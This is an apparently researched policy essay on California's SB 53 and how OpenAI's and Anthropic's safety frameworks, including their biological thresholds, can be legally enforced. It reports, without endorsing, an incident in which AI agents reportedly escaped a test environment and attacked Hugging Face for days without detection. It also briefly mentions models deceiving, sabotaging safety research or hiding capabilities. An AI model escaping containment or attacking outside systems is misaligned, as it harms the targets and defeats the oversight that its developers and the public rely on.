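The case for waiting has become much weaker since then. In September 2026, California enacted laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside safety reviews the same month (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that commits the companies to independent external auditors and an independent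 committee to review the findings. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

There may still be too few people qualified to audit companies well, particularly on chemical and biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is sensitive. Even with enough auditors, if their only task is to compare a company's conduct with its framework, the company still decides what counts as dangerous. Auditors also need authority to judge the framework itself, as verifiers would have under the FRONTIER Act. A legislature could grant that authority without writing any chemical or biological thresholds into law, so the immaturity of the science is a poor reason to let companies alone decide whether their thresholds are adequate.

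## The frameworks published for compliance and how they are enforced

OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to SB 53 by writing a new compliance framework while keeping their older safety policy in use, so each has two public documents about chemical and biological risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its frontier AI framework, but not everything else it publishes about safety. Whether California can enforce a promise therefore depends partly on which document contains it.

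### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI uses one compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is undated. OpenAI probably published it after December 19, 2025, because on that day Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans for the law.

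OpenAI takes its scale of harm from SB 53 but refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", while the statute counts deaths and serious injuries together. The Tokyo subway attack could meet the statutory figure because of its severe injuries, but not OpenAI's. Leaving out injuries probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example of severe harm and writes elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But employees who work from the figure might overlook attacks that mostly injure people.

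| Subject | SB 53 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Help to novices with known threats | No separate threshold | High | Tier 2, in almost the same words |
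| Novel threats or full automation | No separate threshold | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Lesser help | No separate threshold | No level | Tier 1 |
| Response at the top level | Left to the developer | Halt development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |

OpenAI links its tiers only loosely to the 50-death scale. It describes them as abilities that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it gives an incident with more than 50 deaths as one example of such harm. It does not estimate how many deaths a Tier 2 or Tier 3 model could lead to. OpenAI also appears not to have derived the tiers from the statutory figure, because it used the same thresholds when its scale was thousands of deaths, about 40 times the current one.

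Using one threshold for both scales is defensible for novices, because someone who learns to make a known biological weapon might kill 60 people or 6,000. It works less well for attacks that only the lower scale covers. If a model helped a skilled chemist make a known weapon that could kill 200 people, the potential deaths would be far below the Preparedness Framework's figure but four times the compliance framework's. The model would still not reach Tier 2, because the chemist is not a novice, or Tier 3, because the weapon is not new. OpenAI might still notice the danger, since it says it also estimates the probability and severity of CBRN harm.

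OpenAI's compliance framework contains a release rule that SB 53 does not. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk enough. The EU Code similarly allows a release only if the developer finds the risk acceptable. Because California law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, the attorney general could try to fine OpenAI for releasing a model whose risk the company had judged unacceptable, even though California's legislature never enacted a release ban.

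The rule would be hard to enforce because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable and sets no numerical limit. But OpenAI does promise to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. An investigator could compare that record with what OpenAI did.

Other parts of the document commit OpenAI to very little. OpenAI writes that it "may" ask outside experts to help assess a risk or judge its safeguards, which hardly obliges it to do so. The compliance framework also leaves out the Preparedness Framework's strictest commitment, to halt development when a model reaches Critical. Tier 3 covers the same biological capabilities as Critical, but OpenAI attaches no specific response to it.

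### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic separated its documents more clearly. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the new document would address SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary and reflect what Anthropic thought best practices should be, even where they differed from the law.

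The compliance framework covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets tiers for evaluating models in these areas. Anthropic (2026) added harmful manipulation to the list in a July 2026 update to its Transparency Hub. Harmful manipulation is one of the EU Code's four main risks but not one of the causes of catastrophe listed in SB 53, so Anthropic also seems to be using one document for more than one jurisdiction. Neither announcement gives the wording of the CBRN tiers.

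The separation allowed Anthropic to drop radiological and nuclear weapons from the RSP in February 2026 while its compliance framework, according to the July update, still covered them. Someone who read only the RSP might therefore think that Anthropic had stopped assessing those weapons, and the announcements do not mention that the company's best-known thresholds no longer include them.

In the RSP footnote described earlier, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense and leaves SB 53's definition to its compliance framework. It wants the RSP to stay focused on its most central safety measures rather than cover every legal obligation.

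The footnote also lets Anthropic say that a report of low catastrophic risk under the RSP refers to threats to global systems, not to an attack that injures 51 people. It also makes it harder to argue that the RSP is the document SB 53 requires, since that document must address catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

There is a good argument for keeping an ambitious policy outside the law. Anthropic's RSP includes industry-wide recommendations that the company admits it may not meet alone. If every recommendation became a legal duty, the company's lawyers would probably delete most of them, and the public would learn less about what Anthropic thinks safety requires.

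SB 53 protects less than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The company wrote that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic replaced its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It did this openly and explained its reasons, but SB 53 did not require the explanation if the RSP is not Anthropic's frontier AI framework.

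### Other developers and METR's example

SB 53 does not require a new document, so a developer can also use an existing safety policy as its frontier AI framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework from July 2025, xAI's Risk Management Framework from August, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September. Microsoft's policy dates from February 2025 and shares the name Frontier Governance Framework with OpenAI's compliance document. All these versions predate SB 53, so they show what each company could build on but not which document it now treats as legally binding.

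If a company relies on one document, every threshold in it becomes a legal commitment, so precise thresholds carry more legal risk than vague ones. For example, xAI's August 2025 policy requires an answer rate below 5 percent on restricted queries. If xAI used the policy this way and released a model that answered 6 percent of them, the state could prove a violation from a single test. It would be much harder to prove a violation by a company that promised only to prevent "significant" help.

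METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a single document that serves both California and the EU. METR first wrote it around the EU Code and revised it in November 2025, after California enacted SB 53. It labels each passage as coming from the EU Code, SB 53 or neither. If a company kept such labels, readers could much more easily tell which commitments the law requires and which the company added. The added commitments could still be binding, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework and makes no exception for the voluntary parts.

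METR's tier for CBRN risk sets a higher death threshold than the statute. It covers expert-level, interactive guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons capable of causing more than 100 deaths. METR kept that figure when it added SB 53 to the document. A weapon able to kill 70 people would exceed the statutory figure but fall outside the tier.

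METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to obtain. The first reason fits a tier that counts only deaths, but SB 53 also counts serious injuries and property damage. A developer that copied the tier without adding others would have no threshold for some of the harm the statute covers. METR says that its tiers do not cover every scenario and that it does not consider the document state of the art.

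METR decides whether a model has reached the tier by comparing its scores on biology benchmarks with those of three models whose developers had taken precautions: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A model with similar scores is presumed to be in the tier. Outsiders can check this more easily than a company's overall judgment, and it would turn the industry's earlier precautions into a working standard for other developers.

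The presumption has an exception for new evidence, such as a laboratory study of uplift. A developer might cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants could use Claude Opus 4, to argue that its own model is below the tier. The trial had too little statistical power to support that argument, but METR does not specify how strong the new evidence must be.

### Fines, false statements and audits

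Only California's attorney general can bring a civil action for penalties under SB 53. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a framework, failing to follow it, failing to report a critical safety incident, or making a prohibited statement. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation.

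The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer promises to run a filter against questions about biological weapons and leaves it off for 100 days, a court could count one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $100 million.

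SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The good-faith exception applies to both bans, but it covers only statements. A developer that sincerely misreads its framework might escape a penalty for saying it had complied, but the exception does not excuse its failure to comply.

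OpenAI's compliance framework includes the 30-day rule for publishing and justifying material changes. OpenAI's legal team oversees the process, and material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI then records the changes and its reasons in a public changelog within 30 days. It also promises to assess the whole framework at least once a year. These promises are among the easiest to enforce because outsiders can check whether OpenAI met the deadlines.

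Most violations would be harder to detect, because the public can read a framework and a system card but can't watch a company run its tests. The state therefore depends heavily on reports from insiders. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers. According to Latham & Watkins, whistleblowers can sue over violations of those rights and recover their legal fees. These lawsuits are the main exception to the state's control over enforcement.

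*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. It lists the level of detail in the frameworks among California's most important early choices. The contributors think the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They know the subject unusually well, but some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports.

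California's law requires companies to disclose information but does not require an audit, so an official who doubts a company's account of its biological tests has no independent report to compare it with. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028. But if auditors compare a company's conduct only with the framework it published for compliance, they will not examine promises that appear only in a voluntary policy.

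### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute concerned cybersecurity, but the same kind of argument could arise over a biological threshold.

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and treated it as the company's first model at the High level in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. It interpreted the framework as requiring them once a model reaches High.

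OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

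The two sides also disagreed about whether OpenAI had shown that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this capability. The Midas Project argued that the tests could not prove the model lacked it, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work.

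OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, while for autonomy it was enough that the model had not demonstrated the ability. A company may have good reasons to require more evidence for one finding than for another, but OpenAI's framework would have been clearer if it had specified what to conclude in each case when the evidence is uncertain.

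If the dispute had reached a court, the Midas Project could have argued that courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, although a framework is not a contract. OpenAI could have argued that courts are reluctant to penalize someone who had no fair warning of what a rule required. That principle does not fit OpenAI's situation well, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release.

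Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, while a clarification leaves its obligations as they were. If a company can decide what its framework means in the system card for a model it is already releasing, it may never have to acknowledge a change.

The same thing could happen with OpenAI's Tier 2, which covers assistance that "enables" novices to create known threats. If a new model helped only a few more novices succeed, OpenAI could write in the system card that "enables" has always meant that most novices succeed, and leave the model in Tier 1. SB 53 does not define the word, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI had interpreted its framework or revised it without saying so.

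The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

### Which document binds a company that has two

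The Midas Project based its accusation on the Preparedness Framework. That basis would be weaker today, because OpenAI now designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its frontier AI framework. That document is undated, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had published it before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. If not, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the document that SB 53 had required since January 1.

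Press coverage reflects uncertainty about whether OpenAI's safety commitments are legally binding. In February, Nolan described them as legally binding in California. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary rather than legally required. The same version of the policy was in force both times.

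The best argument that a voluntary policy is binding comes from SB 53, which defines a frontier AI framework as documented technical and organizational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework and the RSP both contain such protocols, whatever their titles. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and its compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it approves releases.

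The stronger argument is that only the document a company names as its SB 53 framework is binding. The law requires a developer to write and follow "a" framework, and a company that names one document for that purpose has identified what it is promising to the state. Treating every safety policy as a framework would bind OpenAI to two conflicting scales of harm and discourage companies from publishing more than the minimum. The appendix on approving releases may be an exception, since OpenAI refers to it in the binding document.

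On this reading, OpenAI's duty to halt development at Critical is probably not enforceable under SB 53's compliance rule. Anthropic's planned responses to CB-1 and CB-2 are probably not enforceable either, unless its compliance framework repeats them. Both companies can also revise those promises without justifying the change to California. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. If the new version weakened the biological thresholds but the compliance framework kept the old ones, the old ones would still bind OpenAI in California.

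Voluntary policies still have some legal force because the ban on misleading statements applies wherever a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that promised to halt at a dangerous capability while secretly planning to continue would be making a false statement, whether the promise was in its voluntary policy or its framework. The ban is much less useful against a company that meant its promise but later changed its mind and broke it. If the promise was in a framework, the duty to follow the framework still applies.

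### The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit

The February dispute resumed after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Johnston told Nolan that OpenAI could no longer rely on its earlier defense, because a model that had worked independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy. The argument is persuasive for the models involved in the breach, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

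The breach also exposed a vague phrase in the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Several experts thought the models had reached Critical. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading, but noted that the threshold might require exploiting a more severe kind of flaw than the models had used. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold.

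California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, the department announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

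The state's allegations concern OpenAI's conduct before release. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

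The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Under those older laws, the state is asking the court to order changes as well as impose penalties, while SB 53's own enforcement provision offers only fines. A claim under the unfair competition law can also rest on a violation of another statute, so the caption does not rule out a role for SB 53 in the case.

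This approach could make the choice between two documents less important. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. A state that can sue over any misleading assurance does not need to prove that it appeared in a designated framework, so it could bring a similar case against a developer that exaggerated its biological safeguards in a voluntary policy or a blog post. But none of these allegations has been tested at trial, and a court could decide that a broad promise of safety is too vague to mislead anyone.

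OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a year after lobbying against the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes two proposals in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. One would require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. The other would require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The law currently generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

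Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. The objection has limited force for now because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would matter more if California extended the new rules to smaller developers. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

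OpenAI's proposals would set duties that a company could not weaken by rewriting its own framework. The proposals would do less to reduce chemical and biological risk. A monitoring system can detect a model breaking into a computer network, but a model that can help someone make a weapon may do nothing unusual until a user asks it a question. Developers find that ability by testing for it, and the two proposals would let them choose the biological tests and thresholds.

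### No public chemical or biological case

None of California's publicly known actions against AI developers concerns chemical or biological weapons. The attorney general's office does not confirm investigations, so there may be some that the public has not heard about. The lack of a case is also weak evidence that every company has complied, because a company could skip a biological test without anyone outside noticing, whereas Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it.

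Such a case might begin with the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters for contractor chats, described earlier, which continued for several months after SB 53 took effect. To establish a violation, the state would have to show that Anthropic had promised in its compliance framework to use those filters for contractors, or that it had misled the public about them. A promise in the RSP alone might not be enough. The state would not need to show that anyone had used the chats to plan an attack, because a developer can break its framework without causing harm.
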